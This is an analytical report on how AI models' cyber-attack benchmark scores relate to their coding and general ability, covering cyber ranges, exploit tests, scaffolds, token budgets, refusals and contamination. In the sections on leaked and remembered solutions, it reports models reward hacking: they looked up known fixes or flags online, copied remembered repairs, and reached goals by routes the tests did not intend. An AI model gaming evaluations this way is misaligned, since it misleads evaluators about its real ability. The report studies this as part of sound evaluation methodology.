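Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a harder test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems to a more advanced degree than earlier tools. However, a heavily checked program may have few flaws left for any model to find.

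Anthropic's private test built on OSS-Fuzz, a collection of open-source programs that Google tests automatically, comes closest to a benchmark for finding flaws. A model has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and a crash counts as the lowest level of success. Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 61.5% of trials, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Claude Mythos 5 in 80%. Mythos Preview's odds of causing a crash were about twice those of Opus 4.8. Some of the gap between models may reflect skill at triggering flaws rather than noticing them.

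Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The two advantages are connected, because a model that can build a working exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

This matters for the relationship with coding because the Cyber ECI mostly measures exploit building. If one general ability drove all hacking skills equally, flaw finding should also have jumped in April. A jump in exploit building alone would suggest that something narrower than general ability had improved, and a coding score that follows general ability wouldn't have predicted it.

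### Which models are better or worse at hacking than expected

Six models have both a general score and a score on CTF-Archive, the set of hacking puzzles that CAISI uses. The predictions below come from a straight line fitted to the log-odds of their CTF-Archive scores against their general scores. The last column converts each model's distance from the line into points on the general index.

| Model | General ECI | CTF-Archive, predicted | CTF-Archive, measured | Departure in ECI points |
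|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 61% | 70.5% | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 58% | 48.4% | −2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 49% | 46% | −0.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 39% | 39.3% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 149.3 | 31% | 32% | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 31% | 32% | +0.4 |

The correlation between general scores and the log-odds of cyber scores is 0.90, so general ability explains most of the differences between models. GPT-5.5 stands out as better at hacking than its general score predicts, and Opus 4.8 as worse. Each departure equals about two and a half months of general progress. But the 90% interval for GPT-5.5's general score alone runs from 156.4 to 161.5, so a 3-point departure is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the prediction.

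Mythos Preview scored 65.6% on CTF-Archive, below the 72% expected of a model with Fable 5's general score, so it was not unusually good at hacking on this test. The expected score would be exactly 65.6% for a model with a general score of 160.1, which is close to where the general trend stood in April. The large jump that Epoch AI found on exploit tests and ranges doesn't appear on CTF puzzles.

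Models that hacked better than their general scores predict also tended to code better than predicted on one of the two coding tests that CAISI ran on the same six models, but worse on the other. The residuals on CTF-Archive correlate at +0.82 with those on PortBench, the porting test, and at −0.86 with those on SWE-bench Verified. Both correlations depend almost entirely on GPT-5.5, which did better than predicted on CTF-Archive and PortBench but worse on SWE-bench Verified, and Opus 4.8, which did the reverse. By Fisher's formula, the correlation of 0.82 has an interval from about −0.2 to 0.99. SWE-bench Verified is close to its ceiling and contains faulty tasks, which is a reason to give PortBench more weight, but six models are too few to settle the question.

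Open-weight models show a clearer pattern. The table matches three of them with closed models that performed about as well on AISI's tests.

| Model | General ECI | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Its general ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 |
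| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | "The Last Ones" | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 146.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 |

On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as closed models with slightly higher general scores. On the simulated company network, all three open-weight models did no better than closed models with lower general scores. Each gap is about 2 points, within the uncertainty for any single model, but the gaps all go in the same direction, which we would not expect if the residuals were only noise. AISI suggested two causes for the varying lag, difficulty with long tasks and training for well-known benchmarks, and either could produce this pattern.

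AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking, but it also trailed them by 4 to 5 points in general ability. Only the part of the hacking gap beyond the general gap counts as a departure.

*Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, tests models under identical conditions on finding flaws, creating new capabilities and carrying out attacks. It ranks Claude Opus 5 first, which fits its general score of 161.6, among the highest Epoch AI had recorded by August. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model, ranks seventh. The index combines two dimensions into one score, so a model's rank depends partly on how Booz Allen, which sells cyber security services, weighs them.

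### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI reported the sharpest difference so far between closely related models, on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network over five months with the security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security describes separate sections for corporate work, management, and research. Their defences include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, automated protection software on each machine, and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

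Unlike the earlier range "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has no planted route through the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, and according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the centre's reviewers found no complete route to the target. The model starts on a computer with common hacking tools and no login details. It has to recover the research section administrator's password hash, a scrambled but reusable form of the password. AISI gives the model this goal but no hints.

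| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. AISI had expected no public model to finish the range in 2026. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian that it had expected the range to "remain a challenge for much longer" (quoted in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*). CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that hacking ability had exceeded AISI's forecasts throughout 2026, even though AISI kept raising them.

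A mistake in a router's configuration made the test easier than AISI had intended. It let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI also ran the tests without OpenAI's safeguards, with one Windows security feature switched off and with no human defenders. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

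Even so, chance can't explain the difference between the models. A model that solves the range 76% of the time would have a 5% chance of solving it 11 times in a row, so GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is probably above 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol never found the shortcut that the router mistake created, that single trick could explain some of the gap.

### How a small gain can become a large one

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are much closer on general and coding tests than on cyber tests. Epoch AI's September page on GPT-6 Astra gives it a general score of 167, about 6 points above Sol. That is roughly five months of progress at the usual rate, although the models came out eight weeks apart. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a 6-point gain would mean tasks a little more than twice as long. In coding, Astra scores 7 points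 above Sol on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The two are almost level in a launch-time table published by noze, at 67.0 and 65.1 for coding and 61.2 and 60.9 for general ability.

Hacking tests with graded results show a larger gain than the general and coding tests, but one far smaller than a change from never succeeding to always succeeding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, its test of complete attacks, rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra, which multiplies the odds of success by 3.9. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

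The line fitted above implies that 6 more points of general ability would multiply the odds on CTF-Archive by about 2.2. Scores on Irregular's tests may rise more steeply with general ability, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Astra gained moderately more in hacking than in general ability.

A pass-or-fail range can turn a moderate gain into a total one. Suppose an attack requires getting past five obstacles in turn, and the model has time for 40 attempts at each. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of completing the attack is

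$$P = \left[1-(1-q)^{40}\right]^5$$

The term in square brackets is the chance of getting past one obstacle, calculated the same way as pass@k with k = 40. It is raised to the fifth power because the model has to get past all five.

| Success rate per attempt (q) | Chance of completing the attack (P) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 3% | 17% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 15% | 99% |

A rise from 3% to 10% per attempt multiplies the odds by 3.6, about the same as the gains that Irregular measured. On the range, it raises the model's chance of success from 17% to 93%. At those rates, the weaker model would have about a one-in-seven chance of failing ten runs in a row, and the stronger one a 44% chance of succeeding 11 times in a row. A difference that looks modest on a graded test could therefore produce results as stark as AISI's. The numbers in this example are invented, and real attempts aren't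 independent, since a model that misunderstands an obstacle may fail at it every time.

A real change in how the models work may also have contributed. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. But AISI could see such behaviour only on a range that required it, and Irregular's graded results show that Sol already had some of the necessary skill.

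The same effect hides differences at the top. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved every completed run, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long and cost 2.6 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Time and cost still show progress between models that always succeed.

AISI can give partial credit on "The Last Ones" by counting how many of its 32 known steps a model completes. It can't easily do this on Zero Energy, which has no planted route and therefore no fixed list of steps. The more realistic a range becomes in this respect, the closer its result will be to pass or fail.

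Safety classifications also work like pass-or-fail tests. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber. One way for a model to reach Critical is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's classifications did not change from February to August 2026 and then jumped, although its hacking scores kept rising during those months.

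The threshold also affects the Cyber ECI, because the index includes OpenAI's ranges, scored at pass@16, and SCONE-Bench, scored at pass@8. On such tests, a small increase in a model's chance of success per attempt can raise its score a lot, and the fit doesn't distinguish this from a large improvement in skill.

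## How test conditions change the scores

Scoring a cyber range at pass@16 can turn a small gain in skill into a large gain in score. The evaluator also chooses the token limit, the scaffold, whether safeguards are on and whether the model can look up answers. These choices affect both the scores and the correlation between coding and hacking scores.

### How a condition raises or lowers the correlation

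Test conditions strengthen the correlation when they shift both scores together and weaken it when they change only one. A simple model shows how large each effect can be.

Suppose that, after removing the effect of release date, coding and hacking ability each have variance v across models and correlate at c. A test condition that differs from model to model adds variance w. If it shifts both of a model's scores by the same amount, the measured correlation is

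$$r_{\text{both}} = \frac{c\,v + w}{v + w}$$

If it shifts only the hacking score, the measured correlation is

$$r_{\text{one}} = c\,\sqrt{\frac{v}{v+w}}$$

When the condition matters as much as ability (w = v) and affects both scores, two unrelated skills correlate at 0.5. If it affects only one score, two identical skills correlate at only 0.71. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.75 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

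| Condition | Scores it changes | Usual effect on the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | both | raises it |
| Scaffold | both, if both tests use the same one | raises it, or lowers it if the tests use different scaffolds |
| Refusals | hacking only | lowers it |
| Leaked or remembered solutions | both, if both tests use public tasks | raises it, or lowers it if one test is private |
| Rules for counting cheating | one, if evaluators use different rules | lowers it |
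| Mixed-up model versions | one | lowers it |

A test condition that is the same for every model, such as a single token cap, leaves the correlation unchanged only if it affects all models in the same way, and often it doesn't.

### Token budgets

AISI caps each narrow cyber task at 2.5 million tokens, which it describes as relatively low. It says that without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate time horizons for them. Even on its ranges, where the limit is 100 million tokens, it expects scores would keep rising with a larger budget, especially for recent models.

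Larger token budgets raise both cyber and coding scores. AISI found that models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks, and up to 50 million for some. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* identifies these tasks as Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro.

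Even an identical budget can favour some models. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran eight models on 39 Cybench puzzles, three times each, and then recalculated the scores as if every run had stopped after spending $0.80. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 18.8 percentage points higher with the full budget than with the $0.80 cap, and the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 10.3 points higher. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because it solved most of its puzzles for less than $0.80. Its lead over DeepSeek v4 Flash therefore shrank from 15 points under the cap to 8 with the full budget. A dollar cap also allows a cheaper model more tokens, so it isn't equivalent to a token cap.

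Larger budgets don't raise scores this much on all security tasks. The same researchers tested models on BOTS v1, a set of questions a defender would answer about a simulated company's security logs after an attack. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. A larger budget could therefore raise a coding score while barely changing a defensive security score, which would weaken the correlation between them.

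Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so AISI's token cap probably lowers their cyber horizons more than those of older models. This would make the cyber doubling time look longer than it is. The effect might explain some of the small difference between AISI's 4.7 months for cyber and the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software data, unless METR's limits lower the newest models' horizons to the same extent.

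### Scaffolds

Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, reviewed results on Cybench and two other collections of CTF puzzles. They conclude that in every benchmark, scores differ more between a bare model and the same model working as an agent with tools than between successive generations of models, but they give no figures for this comparison.

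For its *Cyber Model Arena*, the cloud security company Wiz ran the same models on the same security challenges in several scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. The models had no internet access, and Wiz counted the best of three attempts.

| Model | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 26.2% | 36.8% |
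| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 47.0% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.1% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.4% | 38.0% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.6% | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Changing the scaffold changed Opus 4.6's score by up to 21 points, while replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 in the same scaffold raised the score by 3 to 7 points. The Claude models scored highest in Claude Code, the Gemini models in Gemini CLI, and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex, where it scored 24.3%.

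Ten models have scores in all three scaffolds, so we can measure how consistent the test's rankings are. The rank correlation is 0.70 between Claude Code and Gemini CLI, 0.56 between Claude Code and OpenCode, and −0.12 between Gemini CLI and OpenCode. The tasks and models are identical, so the rankings differ only because of the scaffolds and chance. If an evaluator ran a coding test in Gemini CLI and a hacking test in OpenCode, the scores could look unrelated even if both tests measured the same skill.

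Wiz describes 25 model-scaffold combinations but lists 35, and it mentions five task categories but lists four. For Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the overall score equals the score in one category, which looks like a mistake, so the calculations here exclude those models.

The scaffold also affects scores on coding tests. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran models in Terminus-2, a version of Terminal-Bench's minimal scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, scored 37.4% and 52.1%, so it trailed GPT-5.4 by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex.

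The choice can also reverse a ranking. In Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5%, but in the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI published, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%.

Scaffolds affect which tasks a model solves as well as how many. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) ran one model in different scaffolds on the same security challenges with the same budget, and concluded that combining scaffolds works better than using any single one. Its researchers built the software that combines the scaffolds, so they have a stake in that result.

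Some comparisons openly mix test conditions. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, runs open-weight models in Claude Code but takes the closed models' scores from their developers. Part of the gap it shows between open and closed models therefore comes from differences in scaffolds and budgets.

### Refusals and disabled safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, and many also add filters that block answers. A refusal counts as a failure on a hacking test. Coding tests seldom trigger refusals, so safeguards mainly lower hacking scores.

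*Beyond Success Rate* counted refusals in its Cybench runs. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 runs and scored 9.4%. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 before using any tools and scored 0%. The older GPT-5.5 scored 94.1%. Epoch AI's general index ranks the three models in the reverse order, with Fable 5 first and GPT-5.5 last, so its rank correlation with their Cybench scores is −1. Yet Fable 5 is a Mythos model, and Mythos Preview had scored 100% on Cybench.

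Leaving out the refused runs could still make Sol's score misleading. Sol succeeded in all 11 runs it didn't refuse, so it would score 100%, but those runs may have been on easier puzzles that happened not to trigger the safeguards.

The two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, had weaker safeguards than Sol and scored higher, at 79.5% and 65.8%. Terra refused 39 runs and failed only one other. Without the refusal counts, a reader would conclude that Sol, the largest of the three OpenAI models, was the worst at hacking.

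Government institutes can test models without safeguards if the developer agrees, as AISI did with the two Astra models on Zero Energy. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacks the usual restrictions. Most academic researchers have to use the version that customers get. Safeguards alone may therefore cause AISI and a university to get different results for the same model, and the difference will probably grow as developers add stronger safeguards to more capable models.

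### Leaked and remembered solutions

Most coding and vulnerability benchmarks use public material, such as bugs that developers have already fixed or puzzles from past competitions. A model can have seen the solution during training, or it can find the solution while taking the test. Evaluators have also found scoring rules that accept bad solutions or reject good ones. All of these problems affect both kinds of benchmark:

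| Problem | Coding benchmarks | Security benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Solution online or in files within the model's reach | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro | Cybench, SusVibes (security repairs) |
| Solution remembered from training | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro (rarely) | SusVibes, planted flaws in open-source code |
| Scoring accepts bad solutions | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro | CVE-Bench |
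| Scoring rejects good solutions | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro | CyberGym |

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI also tested what models remembered about the tasks. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash repeated details of the problem and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because they knew details that the tests required but the descriptions left out.

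OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated process with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Models have still scored well above 70%, in part because some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work.

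Models can also look up leaked fixes for SWE-bench Pro tasks. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes tests by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An automated reviewer judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts instead of working it out. The model usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's history, which came with the task files. When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

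Opus 4.8 could apparently have written its own fix for about three-quarters of the tasks where it retrieved one. The 63% corresponds to about 55 points of its score, and the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor removed access to the answers.

Newer Claude models gained more from the leaks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test in several programming languages, each model ran at its highest reasoning setting. Removing access to the answers lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than one point, Opus 4.7's by about 4 and Opus 4.8's by about 9. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 fell from 14.8 points to 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent progress came from access to the answers. The two GPT models lost 3 to 4 points. Jain notes that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and Cursor has reason to favour its own private benchmark. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which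 makes the result more credible.

Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Answers to security benchmarks leak in similar ways. When CAISI searched its test records in late 2025, it found that GPT-5 had solved Cybench puzzles three times, and o3 once, by finding the flag or a published walkthrough online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had looked up a newer version of the code in two tasks. On CVE-Bench, several models caused the required damage without exploiting the intended flaw. GPT-4o, for example, made a server unresponsive by sending it endless random data. CAISI found that successful cheating was rare on most of its benchmarks at that time, although models tried it much more often. CAISI's figures cover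 2025 models, and Jain's figures suggest that newer models find leaked answers more often.

*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes how the security company Endor Labs checked its leaderboard, which uses the SusVibes benchmark. This benchmark scores both whether a model's code works and whether it is secure. The company confirmed 182 cases of cheating and attributed 137 of them to models remembering repairs from training. Some models reproduced comments hundreds of characters long, or the official identification numbers of flaws that the task didn't mention. In one case, Opus 4.8 found a repaired copy of the program elsewhere in its working files and copied it character for character.

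After Endor Labs discounted these cases and corrected its scoring of the security tests, the scores for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code fell from 80.7% to 73.7% for working code and from 23.5% to 14.5% for secure code. Of the four newly tested combinations of model and scaffold, those that lost most on one score generally lost most on the other. We would expect this if remembered solutions raise both scores, which would also inflate the correlation between them.

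Whether a score should count what a model remembers depends on what the score is for. Compagna points out that human developers also rely on things they have seen before. A model that remembers known flaws helps an attacker exploit outdated software, but it may be no better at finding new flaws.

Models also differ in how much they can answer from memory. *Beyond Success Rate* gave models the BOTS v1 questions without the logs or any tools. GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol 50.5% and Opus 4.8 50.0%, while Terra earned only 18.4% and Fable 5 14.6%. With the logs and tools, Terra and Sol scored almost the same, at 92.1% and 91.4%, so remembering more answers doesn't always lead to a higher final score. *Beyond Success Rate* also cautions that this test can't show how a model came to know an answer.

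### Cheating rules and model versions

An evaluator who detects cheating must count the attempt as a failure, a success or neither. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on that choice, and METR considers none of these figures robust. If one evaluator counts cheating as failure on a coding test and another doesn't look for it on a hacking test, a model that cheats a lot will seem better at hacking than at coding.

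A model's name can also refer to more than one version. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones". The older version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, the same as the older version. On "Cooling Tower", AISI reported that the older version got stuck on ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial controls. The newer version completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts.

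The older version succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six, a difference that could easily be chance. If the two were equally good, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. The results on "Cooling Tower" also suggest that the newer version was stronger. In any case, an evaluator who pairs a coding score from one version with a hacking score from the other is measuring two different models, which weakens the correlation.

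Reasoning settings can also make scores hard to compare. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 79.5% on its low setting and 91.2% on its highest. That 11.7-point gap is larger than the gap between many of the models in Cursor's table.

### Controls for a clean comparison

An evaluator who wanted to know how closely the two skills are related would need to:

- Run both tests on the same version of each model, at the same reasoning setting, and publish both.
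- Use the same scaffolds on both tests, and more than one of them. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests several combinations of model and scaffold with the same limits, $10 and 90 minutes per task, to separate the two effects. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), by AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia, varied the prompts and tools on Cybench and another set of puzzles and used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each change.
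- Report scores over a range of token budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend.
- Test hacking with safeguards off, or at least publish the number of refusals next to the score.
- Remove project histories and restrict internet access on both tests. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, where most of the solutions are, but warns that stronger models may find other ways round.
- Include private tasks, or tasks newer than the model's training data. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a test of flaws in Java code, scores each model separately on flaws published after its training data ends, which it can't have memorised.
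- Read the records of the runs, and apply the same rule to cheating on both tests.
- Check what the scoring accepts. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the crashes that CyberGym accepts come from the intended flaw, though with only one model and one run.

These controls multiply the number of runs. Two tests, two scaffolds and five repetitions require 20 full passes per model, or 340 passes for 17 models, which is roughly the number of models needed to distinguish a residual correlation of 0.5 from zero. Testing several token budgets needn't add passes, because an evaluator can run each attempt once with a large budget and work out whether it would have succeeded with a smaller one, as long as the models don't know their limits.

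## What vulnerability tasks and software engineering tasks have in common

Coding and hacking scores could rise together even if an evaluator held every test condition fixed, because the tasks involve some of the same work. The amount of overlap varies widely between hacking tests.

### A bug repair and a flaw reproduction side by side

SWE-bench and CyberGym are both built from past fixes in open-source projects. SWE-bench uses ordinary bugs from 12 Python projects, while CyberGym uses 1,507 memory errors from 188 projects, mostly written in C and C++.

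| Step | SWE-bench | CyberGym | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Code from before the fix; a bug report of about 195 words | Code from before the fix; a description of the flaw, typically 24 words; a running copy of the program | Mostly |
| Locating | Find the code that causes the bug | Find the flawed code and the route by which outside input reaches it | Partly |
| Running | Run the project and try out changes | Run the program on trial inputs | Yes |
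| Revising | Change the patch after a failure | Change the input after a failure | Yes |
| Handing in | A patch | An input file that crashes the program | No |
| Checking | Tests that fail before the patch and pass after it | A crash in the old version and none in the repaired one | Same logic |

SWE-bench uses fixed tests to check a repair the model writes. CyberGym does the reverse, using a fixed repair to check what amounts to a test written by the model. The coding benchmark SWT-bench works like CyberGym in this respect, giving the model the same material as SWE-bench but asking it to write tests for an existing repair.

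Wang and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4.1 reproduced a flaw in a program that reads image files. The model spent its first four steps searching the source code for the function named in the description. It then found a sample image, installed a missing tool to inspect it, and built a trial file. When that file didn't crash the program, the model changed it and succeeded at the ninth step. A programmer tracking down an ordinary bug would do most of the same things.

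The two kinds of task differ mainly in what the model has to write. Many SWE-bench repairs change a few lines in one place, while a CyberGym input has to pass through every stage of the program before the flaw, and a single wrong byte can stop it. On the roughly two-thirds of CyberGym tasks where the known crashing input was longer than 100 bytes, the models succeeded only about 10% of the time.

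Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds, two for general coding and two for CTF puzzles. All four had similar success rates, which suggests that the ordinary coding workflow covers much of the task. But they succeeded on different flaws, and together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone.

### From security patches to whole networks

Other hacking tests share more or less with SWE-bench than CyberGym does. The table puts them in rough order, from most overlap to least.

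| Test | What the model gets | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench and CyberBench, patch halves | Source code, a crash report and an input that triggers the flaw | A patch |
| CyberGym and SEC-bench's reproduce half | Source code and a description of the flaw | An input that triggers it |
| CyberBench, reproduce half | Source code, with no description | An input that triggers a flaw |
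| ExploitBench | Source code, a description and the official fix | A script that gains control of the program in stages |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | An exploit that runs unauthorised code |
| CTF puzzles | Depends on the category | The flag |
| Cyber ranges | A foothold on a network | A goal several machines away |

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 flaws from 29 C and C++ projects, with two tasks built from each. The patching task is close to SWE-bench in both form and size. The codebases average 482,000 lines, compared with 438,000 in SWE-bench, and the reference repairs average 17 lines, compared with 33. The check is weaker, though. A patch passes if the program compiles and the crash disappears, so a model could pass while breaking another feature.

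*CyberBench* (2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, closes that gap by also comparing how the patched program and the maintainers' own fix behave on hidden inputs. It has 56 patching tasks and 60 reproduction tasks, all based on flaws newer than CyberGym's. The reproduction tasks don't describe the flaw, so the model has to find one as well as trigger it.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops. It gives the model an input that already triggers the flaw, and the model must turn it into an attack that captures a protected flag. A second AI system then checks whether the attack used the intended flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 the V8 JavaScript engine and 193 the Linux kernel. Models often captured flags in other ways. For example, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 through the intended flaw.

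CTF puzzles vary by category. Web puzzles may come with the site's code, as in the password example from Cybench. Reverse-engineering puzzles usually provide a finished program without its source code, and cryptography puzzles are closer to mathematics than to bug repair. Ranges have the least in common with SWE-bench, because the model has to move between machines and often sees no source code.

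*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) has 16 levels, grouped into tiers, that overlap with software engineering to different degrees. The lowest tier requires only an input that reaches the lines changed by the official fix, which Lee and Brumley describe as mostly an exercise in reading the patch. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each of four stages in its best of three attempts.

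| Model | Reached the repaired code | Triggered the flaw | Gained limited control inside the engine | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
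| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly every model can now do the part that most resembles coding, so the differences between models come from the later stages, which have no counterpart in SWE-bench. If other hacking tests work the same way, their scores should correlate less with coding scores as models master the shared steps.

### How strong a link shared steps would create

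Suppose a model completes a task only if it gets through a series of steps, and its chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. The logarithm of its score is then a sum with one term per step. Let the coding task have A steps and the hacking task B steps, with m steps in common. If every term varies equally across models and any two different steps correlate at c, the two log scores correlate at

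$$r = \frac{m + c\,(AB - m)}{\sqrt{A\,(1 + c(A-1))\;B\,(1 + c(B-1))}}$$

If the skills behind the steps are unrelated (c = 0), the correlation reduces to m/√(AB), where m is the number of shared steps and A and B are the number of steps in each task. A bug repair and a flaw reproduction with four steps each, three of them shared, would correlate at 0.75. A four-step bug repair and a six-step network attack with one step in common would correlate at 0.20. Scores can therefore correlate strongly without any general ability, which was Thomson's objection to Spearman.

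Scores on repository-based vulnerability tests should track coding scores most closely, and scores on ranges and cryptography puzzles least. But if the steps also improve together, the expected difference shrinks. With c = 0.5, the two correlations become 0.95 and 0.86, and the gap between them falls from 0.55 to 0.09. That is about the same as the gap between Epoch AI's median correlations within and across benchmark categories. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 70 models.

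### Testing the prediction on published scores

The table lists hacking tests in order of how much their tasks should overlap with coding. The first three correlations are newly calculated from published scores, and the others come from the comparisons described earlier.

| Hacking test | Coding test | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code in Endor Labs' tests | Working code on the same tasks | 4 | 1.00 |
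| CyberGym | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 1.00 |
| ExploitGym | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 4 | 0.80 |
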